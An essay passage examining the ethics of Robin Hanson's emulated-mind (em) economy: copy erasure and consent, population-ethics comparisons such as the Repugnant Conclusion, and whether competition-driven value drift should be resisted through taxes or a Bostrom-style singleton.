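**Identity isn't what matters.** Parfit thought we should ask what the copy's ending destroys instead of whether the copy is the same person as the original. He imagined a machine that creates his replica on Mars but fatally damages his own heart, leaving him a few days to live while the replica carries on. He argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because somebody will go on with his memories, character and plans. In the comments on a post by Caplan on Econlib (2009), Zack M. Davis similarly suggested that we should work out what happens before worrying about what to call it. At five o'clock, the world loses one day of a bookkeeper's memories and whatever she had begun to think about. The firm has the audit,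 and nobody has to grieve because her friends still have her.

Parfit's approach seems the best of the three for this case, partly because the copy loses just as little whether Nozick or Lewis is right about how to count people. But "about as good as survival" is easier to accept for someone who has always thought of a replica as a continuation, such as the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth. His *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) argues that preserving a brain and later uploading it is a cure for death. Caplan, by contrast, wrote in the same Econlib post that people who promise immortality have to twist the English language. Volunteers for a destructive scan would mostly think like Hayworth, so the em economy would start with a population that had already taken his side. Their calm about deletion would be sincere, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that they were right.

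### A copy that works for a year

Now suppose that the copy works for a year on a confidential merger, and the firm then erases it to protect the secret. On the process view, the year makes little difference, since the firm ends one person in either case. On Parfit's view, it matters a great deal, because the copy may have changed in ways the original hasn't. It may have fallen in love with a colleague, quarrelled and made up with an old friend, or come to regret becoming a bookkeeper. The original, who has spent the year living her own life, continues the person they both used to be, but not what the copy has felt and done since.

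The party comparison weakens in the same way. Forgetting an evening is a very small loss, but someone who wakes up to find a year missing, including a marriage, has suffered a serious loss even though nobody has died. So Hanson's comparison, taken at face value, supports erasing the one-day copy and counts against erasing the one-year copy, with no obvious point at which the change happens. This problem may be rare in the economy Hanson describes, because he expects most spurs to last only hours, and a worker who has learned for a year is worth keeping. Some long-lived copies would still be erased to protect secrets or because their projects were cancelled.

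One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed that the law treat all copies of the same original as one citizen, a clan with one vote that could decide which copies to keep. Another doubted that the law could stop a clan from abusing its members if the clan could kill them without penalty. The critic added that copies range from exact duplicates to something more like a child, so the law would have to specify when a copy had changed enough to leave. The first participant then suggested a yearly quota of copies that could leave, which would depend on economic growth. Copies waiting for a place could run very slowly, or the clan could switch them off and store them.

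Consent becomes harder to rely on as the copy changes. The bookkeeper who agreed at nine in the morning had an interest in getting the audit done. If the copy is a new person, she can object at five to five without breaking her word, because somebody else made the promise and she only remembers it. Even if she is the same person, there is a case for letting her withdraw, since we let people withdraw from medical experiments they volunteered for, and erasure is more final. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A similar principle for human ems would mean taking the copy's objection as seriously as her original's.

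A firm could ask each copy at the end of its shift whether it would rather not end, and store those that say yes. A stored copy could run again one day. One member of the reading group raised the possibility, without claiming it was plausible, that people will develop strong intuitions that "he's dead" and "he's not running" are importantly different. But storage could be expensive. At $100 a year, running a copy for eight hours costs about 9 cents. If storing a mind costs $1 a year, as in the earlier example of a slow retiree, storing the copy for one year would cost about eleven times as much as running it for its whole working life. Storing only the differences between the copy and the original might be far cheaper, at least for a copy that is only a day old.

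## Could a vast number of modest lives make the better future?

Suppose ems consent to their work, nobody wrongs them, and each has a life worth living. Their world might still be worse than a smaller one whose members live much better. Hanson expects many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, because each needs so little. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine an amount of energy that could either keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year. Anyone judging the em economy therefore has to decide how far additional lives can make up for a lower quality of life. Population ethics studies this question, and its main theories lead to different judgments of the em world.

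### Sums, averages and thresholds

These theories start from a number for each person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it, although people disagree about which actual lives are at zero. For n people, the numbers are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ.

The total view adds everybody's welfare together:

value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A world can therefore improve if its people become better off or if it gains a new person whose life is above zero. A total utilitarian thinks we should bring about whichever world has the largest sum of welfare.

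The average view divides that sum by the number of people:

value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

A new person now improves the world only if they are better off than the average.

The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding:

value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If c is 5, adding someone at welfare 3 makes the world worse by 2, even though that person's life is good for them. If c is zero, the view is the same as the total view.

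The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up person-affecting views by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. The strictest version counts only gains and losses to people who already exist, so a trillion contented ems would add nothing, and the em economy would be good or bad only for its effects on the humans who existed before it. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject this version, because it gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. A popular asymmetric alternative holds that creating a miserable life is bad, but that creating a happy one is not good in itself.

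### A trillion ems against ten billion people

Suppose World A contains 10 billion people at welfare 80 and the em world contains 1 trillion ems at welfare 2. The table also includes the case where we have slightly overestimated the ems' welfare and it is really −0.5.

| View | World A | Em world at 2 | Em world at −0.5 | Em welfare at which the worlds tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 2,000 billion | −500 billion | 0.8 |
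| Average | 80 | 2 | −0.5 | 80 |
| Critical level of 5 | 750 billion | −3,000 billion | −5,500 billion | 5.75 |

At welfare 2, the total view ranks the em world far above World A, and the other two views rank it far below. At −0.5, all three rank World A higher. The asymmetric view assigns the ems' lives a total value of zero at welfare 2 and −500 billion at −0.5, so on that view the ems can lower a world's value but never raise it.

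The fall from 2 to −0.5 is about 3% of the distance between zero and a life in World A, and nobody can measure welfare that finely. If ems rated their lives just below neutral, as the people surveyed in Calcutta did, a total utilitarian would be unsure whether their world was very good or very bad. A larger population wouldn't settle the question, because it would increase the size of the total without changing whether it is positive or negative. With 100 trillion ems, the worlds have equal total welfare when each em's welfare is 0.008, so the comparison depends almost entirely on whether em lives are above or below zero.

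A total utilitarian doesn't have to be certain, though. If the only possibilities were 2 and −0.5, the em world would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of 2 was more than 52%. If the bad possibility were −2, the chance of 2 would have to be more than 70%.

The choice of 2 is also only an assumption. Welfare isn't income, and an em with no savings but a pleasant virtual home and work it loves might have a welfare level of 40. The em world would then be better on the total view and the critical-level view, and World A would remain better only on the average view.

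### The Repugnant Conclusion

The em world at welfare 2 closely resembles an example that Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. According to the total view, for any population of at least 10 billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the example above, matching World A takes 400 billion lives at welfare 2, or 80 trillion at welfare 0.01.

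The total view is hard to reject for this reason because the alternatives have problems of their own. Parfit reached the conclusion through small steps, which shows how hard it is to avoid. Start with World A, and add a trillion ems at welfare 2 without affecting any of the humans. It seems odd to say that this makes the world worse, since nobody loses anything and the ems are glad to exist. Now suppose everyone, human or em, ends up at welfare 3. The total rises from 2,800 billion to 3,030 billion, the average rises slightly, and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement. If the first step didn't make things worse and the second made them better, a world of a trillion people at welfare 3 is no worse than World A.

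The average and critical-level views both block the first step. Adding the ems lowers the average from 80 to about 2.8, and with a critical level of 5 it lowers the value from 750 billion to −2,250 billion. But both views have problems of their own. If everyone in the world is in agony at −80, adding more people at −70 raises the average, so on the average view it is an improvement. The critical-level view leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. With the critical level still at 5, adding a trillion ems at welfare 2 lowers the value by 3,000 billion, while adding 100 billion people at −20 lowers it by only 2,500 billion. On this view, it is therefore better to create 100 billion people with terrible lives than a trillion with lives worth living.

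Parfit later suggested that the best things in life might be better than any amount of the merely pleasant. In his example, no quantity of muzak and potatoes could make up for the loss of Mozart. On this view, whether ems keep love, art and friendship matters much more than how many ems there are. But we can imagine a series of worlds between Mozart and muzak, each slightly drabber and much more populous than the last. If Parfit is right, then somewhere in the series a barely noticeable drop in quality must outweigh any increase in numbers. Larry Temkin avoids this conclusion by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. His solution makes it hard to rank three or more futures.

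Other philosophers accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that many lives in rich countries may not be far above zero, so the larger population might live much as we do. Michael Huemer argues that our intuitions are unreliable because we can't grasp such large numbers. Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each look hard to deny. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. So Bostrom's sympathisers can't dismiss the em world just by pointing out that it resembles Parfit's example, and Hanson's can't treat the total view as the default.

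### How The Age of Em evaluates its own era

In the *Choices* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that whether his scenario is good or bad depends on the criteria. He writes that for people who care only about the near future, the em era has zero value however it turns out. People who care mainly about the very distant future should judge the era by its effects on later ages, which he puts beyond the scope of the book.

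He then draws on a 2013 study by Paul Bain and colleagues to describe how people usually judge distant futures. In his account, people asked about society in 2050 cared little about population, pleasure, wealth, poverty, freedom, crime or scientific progress. They cared a bit more about self-discipline, respect for tradition, equality, meaning in life and the environment, but mostly about whether future people would be warm, honest and caring. Hanson suggests this is because we think about the far future abstractly, and abstract thinking may partly serve to show others that we respect the right norms.

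Population and pleasure, which the total view multiplies together, were both among the things that hardly mattered. Hanson's ems might do fairly well by the standard that did matter. According to the book's website, he expects ems to be more agreeable and trusting than we are, and to lie and commit crimes less. His forecast is mixed on the middle group of concerns, with more self-discipline and tradition but also more inequality between families, firms and cities.

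However, the study supports a narrower claim than the one Hanson draws from it. Bain and colleagues had 595 people imagine a future in which, for example, governments had stopped climate change or legalised marijuana, then checked which expected changes in society were associated with support for that policy today. Only the expectation that people would be kinder was consistently associated with support. This finding is about support for familiar policies, and may not apply to what people would care about if the alternatives were misery and extinction.

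Hanson says in Overcoming Bias that the book "neutrally reviews many approaches" to judging the em world. Baum nevertheless calls it pro-em and its case unpersuasive. He quotes a proposal to subsidise technologies that would bring the em era sooner, which does seem to assume that the era is worth reaching. But in the same passage Hanson also proposes subsidies to make the transition smoother, more equal and more transparent, which someone who dreaded the em era could also support.

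A passage on charity raises the population question more directly. In his review of Hanson's book, Peter McCluskey objects that most ems seem too comfortable to deserve charity for being poor, but he thinks Hanson may also be hinting at a better argument, that donations could increase the number of happy ems. If an em costs $100 a year to run, a donor with $100 could pay to run an extra em for a year or give the money to a poor person who is already alive. On the strict person-affecting view, the first gift does no good to the em it creates, while on the total view it might do more good than the second.

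### What Hanson and Bostrom commit themselves to

In the exchanges described so far, Hanson never says that he accepts the total view. He comes closest when he talks about people who don't exist yet. When a participant in *Superintelligence 18* wanted universal abundance, Hanson replied that this would require strict limits on population, and so would mean abundance for those already alive and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". His reply conflicts with strict person-affecting views, which deny that anyone can be deprived by never existing. He also appealed to the total value of the future when he replied to Caplan on Econlib about human extinction.

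But his clearest endorsement of the em world is compatible with several theories. When he said that adding trillions of ems "sounds good to me", he specified that they would live about as well as the humans they were joining. This is an easier case than the choice between World A and the em world. If humans and ems are both at 80, the addition is a gain on the total view and on any critical-level view with a level below 80, and it is neutral on the average view. We can't tell from his answer whether he would trade 10 billion excellent lives for a trillion modest ones.

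In another passage, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson says that the em era might contain far more creatures "who consider their lives worth living" and might be better at preventing extinction. He says a person who rejected the era would be giving these up, but allows that they might still be true to their own values.

Bostrom is no easier to classify. The abstract for *Astronomical Waste* on his website describes starlight falling on empty space as a resource that an advanced civilisation could have used to create "sentient beings living worthwhile lives". This treats missing good lives as a loss, as the total view does. But *Infinite Ethics*, another of his papers summarised on the same page, warns that theories that add up value may break down completely if the universe is infinite. If it already contains infinitely many happy and sad people, adding a trillion ems leaves both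 totals unchanged. Bostrom examines several solutions and finds that none works perfectly.

Bostrom's paper with Shulman examines what several theories imply and recommends a compromise between them. Suppose we have to divide an advanced civilisation's resources between humans and digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as the ideal. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. In Hanson's scenario, where the economy doubles every month, after 14 months 0.01% of output would exceed all of today's output.

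The compromise is a way to act well without knowing which theory is true, so it is poor evidence that Bostrom has chosen one. It also works only if someone can enforce it once digital minds are a vast majority, and Shulman and Bostrom consider enforcement the harder problem.

### Judging the em world against the best alternative

A total utilitarian doesn't have to side with Hanson just because em lives are worth living. They would have to if the only alternative were World A, but an advanced civilisation could use the same hardware for something else. If that use would create more total welfare, the total view counts the difference as a loss. Economists call the value of the best option given up an opportunity cost.

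Suppose a better-organised future, World C, could support 500 billion people at welfare 40. Its total welfare would be 20,000 billion, ten times that of the em world. The em world would still beat World A by 1,200 billion, but choosing it when World C was available would mean giving up 18,000 billion.

Something like World C seems possible. An employer pays for an em's happiness only as far as it improves the em's work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution limited our pleasures too, with hunger regulating the pleasure of eating and boredom dulling almost every other pleasure. Digital minds designed for their own benefit could do without many of these limits. Nobody in Hanson's scenario could redesign ems in this way, but a later civilisation might.

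MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that a future can be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short of what was possible. He illustrates this by supposing that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%.

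We can also use these figures to weigh Hanson's suggestion that an em civilisation would be better at avoiding extinction. If ems raised the chance of survival from 80% to 100% but lowered the value of a surviving future from 10% of the best to 8%, the expected value would stay the same. If they lowered it to 5%, the em route would be worse even with survival certain. Bostrom's fear that competition could permanently waste our potential is about the value of a surviving future.

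So a total utilitarian has to ask which choice is more likely to lead to World C. If the em world would last and rule out anything better, staying in World A would be the better choice if it left more than about a 6% chance of reaching World C. But the em world might itself lead to World C. If it had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance from World A would have to be more than about 16%.

Hanson's ratings seem to depend on this kind of reasoning, because the 5 he gave to reaching the em stage partly reflected its "decent chances to continue further". If the em era lasted only a year or two, a total utilitarian would care much less about how the ems lived than about what they left behind, and *The Age of Em* does not go past the em era.

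### Does the thousandth copy count as much as the first?

The sums so far count each of the trillion ems as a separate source of value, although most of them might descend from about 1,000 humans. On the total view, the em world at welfare 2 remains better than World A only if each em counts for at least 40% of a person.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines the extreme case, in which two brains are in exactly the same state. Duplication is his name for the thesis that there are then two experiences, and Unification for the thesis that there is only one, with two physical bases. He defends Duplication, mainly by showing what would follow if Unification were true. Creating an exact copy of a brain already in severe pain would add no pain, so it would not be wrong. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, and Unification would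 then imply that nothing we did could cause any pain or pleasure. It would also imply that your own brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom could find only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table and a surgeon who swaps them piece by piece. Since there is no point at which you move across the table, he concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that this is a puzzle about which person is where, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whatever the answer.

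Duplicating ems also makes it harder to count experiences. If every wire in an em's computer were sliced lengthwise and the halves gradually insulated from each other, one computer would become two, each running the same mind. Bostrom argues that the second experience appears when the halves can no longer affect each other, and that if the insulation is only partly reliable, there can be a fractional number of experiences. On this view, a firm that ran an em on two independent machines in case one failed would create twice as much happiness or misery, without the em or anyone else noticing.

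Exact duplicates would probably be rare in Hanson's economy anyway. A thousand spurs copied from the same saved mind would receive different tasks, so their experiences would differ from the first second. Even someone who accepted Unification would have to count nearly all of the spurs' working hours separately.

A different objection is that a world of near-identical lives lacks variety, and that variety is valuable in itself. Bostrom's argument doesn't answer this, because it concerns the amount of experience, not the value of each experience. Someone who valued variety highly enough could count the billionth contented John as well under 40% of a person, and would then prefer World A. But it would be monstrous to discount the billionth John's suffering because so many other Johns had suffered the same way. Anyone who discounts repeated happiness therefore still needs to count repeated pain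 in full, which makes a world of copies riskier than it looks in the table.

Spurs cause a separate problem for the average and critical-level views, because those views depend on where one life stops and another begins. Suppose an em works 1,000 pleasant shifts that each add 0.08 to its welfare. Its lifetime welfare is 80, and with a critical level of 5 its life has a value of 75. If 1,000 spurs work one shift each instead, and we count each spur as a separate person, the value is −4,920 and the average falls from 80 to 0.08, though every hour feels the same. The total is 80 in both cases. Shulman and Bostrom note in passing that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, and the verdict on both views could depend on the answer. A defender could set the critical level per hour of experience, or treat a spur as part of its original's life, but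 the second solution is much less convincing for a copy that has lived on its own for a year.

### How much does a year count at a thousand times human speed?

If the welfare figures are per year of life, we also need to know whether those are subjective or calendar years, because a typical em would experience about a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from living longer. If so, the em world's lead over World A on the total view grows from 2.5:1 to 2,500:1 over any calendar year.

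They add that speed matters even to people who reject the total view. Someone alive today who became a fast em could enjoy thousands of extra years before their human friends had aged noticeably. A person-affecting view would count this as a benefit because the person already exists.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) disputes that subjective time matters in itself. He first separates how long an experience feels from how long we believe it lasted. If you were in pain for six minutes but thought it was five, you are no better off. For felt duration to matter, something about the experience itself would have to be different, and it is hard to say what that is for an em. Time drags for a person who is bored or in pain, but a fast em going about its usual day would feel time pass normally. Mogensen considers two attractive accounts of felt duration and argues that on neither would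 a longer felt duration make a pain worse or a pleasure better. He doesn't conclude that we should measure by clock time instead, though he finds this more plausible than it first appears. Perhaps neither measure is fundamental. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between them as an open question.

Measuring happiness by clock time leads to strange results for ems. A computer could run an em's happy day at half the speed, so that the em had exactly the same thoughts and feelings over twice as many hours. The em could never tell the difference, yet its day would count as containing twice as much happiness. Mogensen rejects the argument that digital reproductions of an experience establish subjective time as the right measure, but those who reject subjective time still have to explain what the em gained from the slower computer.

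Whether we measure life in subjective time or clock time would change which ems mattered most. Ignoring storage costs, $100 a year could run either one em at human speed or 1,000 retirees at a thousandth of that speed. Each retiree would experience less than nine hours in that year. In subjective time, the money buys one year of life either way, so a total utilitarian should care about how much hardware is running, not how fast the ems run. In clock time, it buys one year of life for the single em but 1,000 years for the retirees, who could then hold most of the value in Hanson's world.

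## Should competition be left to change our descendants' values?

Anyone who adds up the value of em lives has to decide what makes a life good, and ems might disagree with us about that. Hanson expects them to care more than we do about work, honour and hierarchy, and less about leisure and variety. Further competition might remove love or even consciousness. These would be cases of value drift, a change in what a society or its descendants care about, especially one that its earlier members would reject. The values of past societies have drifted too, and Hanson and his critics disagree about what follows from that.

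### Disowning our descendants

Hanson compares people appalled by his forecasts to parents thinking of disowning a child. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he accepts that disowning can make sense, because a child can betray its parents' deepest values. But he says the parents should first study the child's life and ask how deeply they hold the value in question. If the child refuses to fight for the nation or works for a cigarette manufacturer, the parents might decide after some thought that their patriotism or dislike of smoking was only an opinion they had picked up in support of something that matters more to them.

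He adds that foragers who lived alongside farmers often strongly criticised the farmers' way of life, and that farmers have criticised industrial culture in the same way. Many of these foragers and farmers must have been tempted to disown descendants like us. But Hanson says that people who fight to prevent the em era may be true to their core values, and that if they still want to disown their descendants after studying them, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

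This is a good reason to read about ems before condemning them. But parents who disown a child already have that child, and nobody has made an em yet, so declining to create an em economy is closer to deciding not to have children. Someone could think we would owe ems loyalty and decent treatment once they existed, and still prefer a future without them.

The historical examples are also less reassuring than they seem. In *Our Past*, a collection of his blog posts, Hanson writes that farmers worked longer than foragers at more tedious and less healthy jobs, suffered more stress and suicide, and more readily accepted slavery. A forager who foresaw this and tried to stop farming might have been right, at least about the next several thousand years. We are glad that farming spread partly because it led to us. Any generation will find that history led to its own values, so our approval of past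 changes is weak evidence that we should approve of the next one.

Earlier generations mostly died before they could see the values they would have hated. Humans in the em era might live to see such values, because at the speed Hanson expects, em culture could change as much in one calendar year as Europe's has since the Norman Conquest.

### Has any generation chosen its future?

Hanson also argues that human values can drift without new technology. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he writes that human culture already allows a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits. Ems would inherit this flexibility, and changes to their brains might add to it. He therefore doesn't see why people who worry about value drift should worry about AI in particular.

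Hanson grants that faster change is worse for someone who cares about the next century but not the distant future, because more change would happen within that century. But he thinks our concern for others should fade with the amount of change between us and them, however many years that change takes. On this view, a human in the first year of the em era should feel about as distant from the ems of the second year as from any other people a thousand years of change away.

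The post itself is by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, who argues that humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting, or that states, slavery and disease would spread along with it. As long as competition is strong or there is a lot of random drift, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future." He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry about losing control of it, and suggests some clearer worries:

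- Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future, by coordinating strongly and then making some things permanent.

In an em economy, one of these worries could come true without another. An em whose owner can erase it has very little influence over its own life, but if employers copy only people who love their work, it may be quite satisfied. Bostrom is mainly concerned about missing the chance to take control. Garfinkel points out that missing it is a loss only if the generation that took control would choose something better than what would have happened anyway.

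He also distinguishes how much freedom we have to choose an outcome from how bad the outcome is. Hunter-gatherers may have had no more say over farming than we will have over AI, but he thinks the result of AI could be much worse by our values than farming was by theirs. So even if nobody chose past changes like farming, we still have reason to worry about the future.

Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson about how flexible human values are. He thinks our biology strongly biases us towards some values, and that AI systems needn't share those biases. One commenter thought that the values of people 150,000 years ago, people today and the ems in Hanson's book don't differ much on an absolute scale. If so, the case for tolerance is much better for early ems, who would still want friends and respect, than for whatever minds engineers later build from them.

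Some people might go further than Garfinkel and doubt that anyone can predictably improve a distant civilisation's values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that someone who has this doubt, and who thinks a future with a civilisation is better than an empty one, could no longer see preventing an AI takeover as a predictable way to improve the long-term future, because machines that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who uses this doubt to defend the ems' values would therefore have to be just as relaxed about the values of those machines.

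### Approving in advance

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander attacks an argument that he finds infuriating. Its proponents say that our traditionalist ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, and that they were wrong. They conclude that we would also be wrong to object to whatever our descendants believe, so we should approve of it now. Alexander thinks people can say this only because they imagine descendants who are slightly more progressive than themselves.

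Alexander's evidence is the reaction to a science-fiction story set in a fairly ordinary future of starships and aliens, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating about this. Alexander argues that we have to think about such futures to find out whether we really would accept any change in values. He credits Hanson with describing a future that upsets even people who claim not to mind value drift, but isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself.

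Alexander concedes to Hanson that our ancestors would have been horrified by us. He also finds it hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world where everyone happily works eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who would. But he notes that the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, engineered and drugged into contentment, also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He asks whether he might defend his values to the end even though he knows they are "provincial and arbitrary".

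As Alexander argues, people can probably justify fighting for their values even if later generations might abandon them. A person who gave up every value that somebody might later abandon would have no grounds for objecting to any future. We learn most of our values, including the ones we are surest of, from the people around us, so their local origin alone can't discredit them. But a slave owner in 1700 could have defended slavery with the same argument, so it doesn't establish which values are worth fighting for.

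Hanson's advice to look for core values helps with that. The slave owner who examined his opinions carefully might have found that he cared about fairness, or about his own family's freedom, and that slavery fitted badly with both. Hanson wants people to do this before they reject the future. Alexander insists that they may still reject it afterwards, which Hanson has already granted, so they mostly disagree about how much weight to give a first reaction of horror.

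Neither Bostrom nor Hanson says that the winners of a competition deserve to win, and Bostrom explicitly denies it with his example of a plague that kills every mammal. If it is sometimes acceptable to resist drift in our descendants' values, we still need to know how to do it.

### Why a ban would fail

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom sees only two remedies if competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who enjoy things like friendship and art for their own sake. Society could prevent fitter but less valuable types from arising, or it could change conditions so that eudaemonic agents become the fitter type.

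Random copying errors would be fairly easy to prevent, because an upload could check several times that a new copy was identical to itself before running it. But new types can arise in other ways. Uploads that share mental modules might combine them with unexpected results, and an upload that adds a new ability might find that its priorities change too. Even normal growing up or a persuasive new idea can turn someone into a ruthless competitor. Preventing all of this might require a society that banned experimentation and never reorganised itself, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

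A ban on new types would also come too late. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them compete, and they would only have to be scanned once. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population, though he thinks laws against particularly dangerous kinds of mind might still help.

### Taxing the winners

The other remedy is to change which traits lead to success. Bostrom doesn't regard this as protecting the weak, because laws and institutions already affect which people and organisations flourish. His main example is taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that keep their abilities together.

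To see why he prefers a tax to a ban, suppose that an em lawyer with a whole mind costs $100 a year to run and one who outsources most of her thinking costs $90. Competition would push the wage towards $90, and the first lawyer could no longer pay for her hardware. A yearly tax of $12 on outsourcers would raise the second lawyer's cost to $102, so the first would get the work. But an accountant who could cut her costs from $100 to $60 by outsourcing would still do so, because she would pay only $72 including the tax. A ban would waste $40 a year for every such accountant, while the tax would raise $12 that could go towards the subsidy.

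Bostrom would let mindless agents win some jobs over whole minds. He would restrict these agents only where they left fewer resources for beings who can enjoy those resources.

### Why not leave it to the market?

An economist might question whether any policy is needed, since people who value eudaemonic lives can pay for them. They could invest in the most efficient machines, even if those are mindless, and later spend the profits on music and friendship. We don't usually think governments need to tax investment to make sure people eventually enjoy themselves.

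In a July 2025 talk, *Video and Transcript of Talk on Can Goodness Compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more general version of this idea, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, someone with good values has no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources and differ only in how they finally use those resources.

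Ems on subsistence pay would have trouble doing this, since they have no savings to invest. But biological humans and the few ems who own capital could try. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that it would be enough.

If property rights are imperfect, powerful agents with no interest in leisure might rob those who value it, in a coup, through many small thefts, or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Each side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the less productive side to lose more than it gained. Even perfect enforcement would not protect unowned resources in space, which would go to whoever arrived first.

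Postponing enjoyment works only if investors and their descendants still want it when the time comes. Suppose 1% of the remaining eudaemonic ems lose interest in everything but work in each year they experience, and none ever regain it. At a thousand times human speed, only about one in 23,000 would be left after one calendar year. If the rate were 0.1%, about 37% would be left. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) describes a similar worry that competing AIs might lose the values people initially gave them.

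Many people might want eudaemonic beings to exist in the distant future without wanting to pay for it themselves. Suppose guaranteeing this would cost $50 million and is worth $100 to each of a million people. They would all gain if everyone paid $50. But each person's $50 is only a millionth of the total, so each is tempted to free ride by keeping the money and hoping that the others pay.

Carlsmith adds that a good agent can't copy some rivals' strategies without defeating its own purpose. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for making paperclips, would be foolish to do the same. He also suggests that agents who don't care what their descendants value could avoid spending resources on controlling those values.

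Locusts make the problem harder than an ordinary arms race. Two countries building weapons would both rather spend the money on something else, so they have a reason to sign a treaty. Locusts would rather keep growing, so they have no reason to sign one, and somebody would have to stop them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith isn't sure how realistic such agents are, but he thinks competition creates some pressure toward them, because anyone who starts to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage.

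### Why it would take the whole world

A single country could tax outsourcing at home, but its economy would then grow more slowly than its rivals'. Suppose two em powers start out equal. One doubles its economy every month, and the other, because of its taxes, takes 10% longer. The second power's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to about 18% after two years and about 2% after five. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might abandon its taxes well before anyone overtook it.

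Although its share would fall, the taxed economy would still be more than three million times larger after those two years than when it started. If its rivals left it alone, its citizens could keep their music and friendships indefinitely while owning a shrinking part of the world. Bostrom doubts that the rivals would leave it alone, and even if they did, he would count the resources that went to them as wasted.

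Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could stop competition from changing our descendants' values, because a world order without competitors can't be outcompeted. It would also have to regulate its internal affairs so that no group within it grew strong enough to overturn its constitution.

Bostrom considers whether competition might eventually produce this result by itself. In a war over resources, eudaemonic agents probably wouldn't all be on one side. Coalitions would bargain for allies, and mind scanning might let agents prove that their commitments were permanent. Some eudaemonic agents could end up on the winning side with their safety permanently guaranteed. But the winning coalition would then be a singleton formed through a destructive war, and he thinks it would be better to create one directly.

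### Could anyone be trusted with that power?

Bostrom ends his essay by warning that his own remedy, a singleton, would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He says the question of which policies to promote now is separate.

Carlsmith illustrates the danger with the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Hanson's worried parents only cut their children off, but a singleton might prevent some kinds of descendant from existing or growing up. Carlsmith observes that people like central control when they picture their favourite version of it, but they may end up with a different one. He mentions totalitarianism and the milder failings of guilds and monopolies, which keep out newcomers and stop learning.

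A well-meaning singleton could also protect the wrong values. If a world government had made its founders' values permanent in 1700, it might have preserved slavery and the authority of kings. We may be making equally serious mistakes, and a government that stopped values from drifting would keep us from correcting them.

Bostrom replies that a singleton needn't be a dictatorship or impose a single culture. It could be a democracy or a stable alliance of great powers, and it could have only a few rules, which hardly disturbed anyone's life. It could also allow new ways of living, because it could still step in later if one of them turned out badly.

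This answers the objection that a singleton must be stifling, but a singleton would find it hard to do the job Bostrom gives it without being intrusive. To tax mindless outsourcers and subsidise conscious minds, officials would have to tell them apart. They couldn't do so from an em's work or its own account of its feelings, so they would probably need to inspect minds directly. Even with few laws, the government might need to know more about its citizens than any government in history. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form.

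In a democratic em world, most voters would soon be ems, whose values competition had already shaped. If they could change the constitution freely, the drift would continue through elections, but if they couldn't, the founders' values would be permanent after all.

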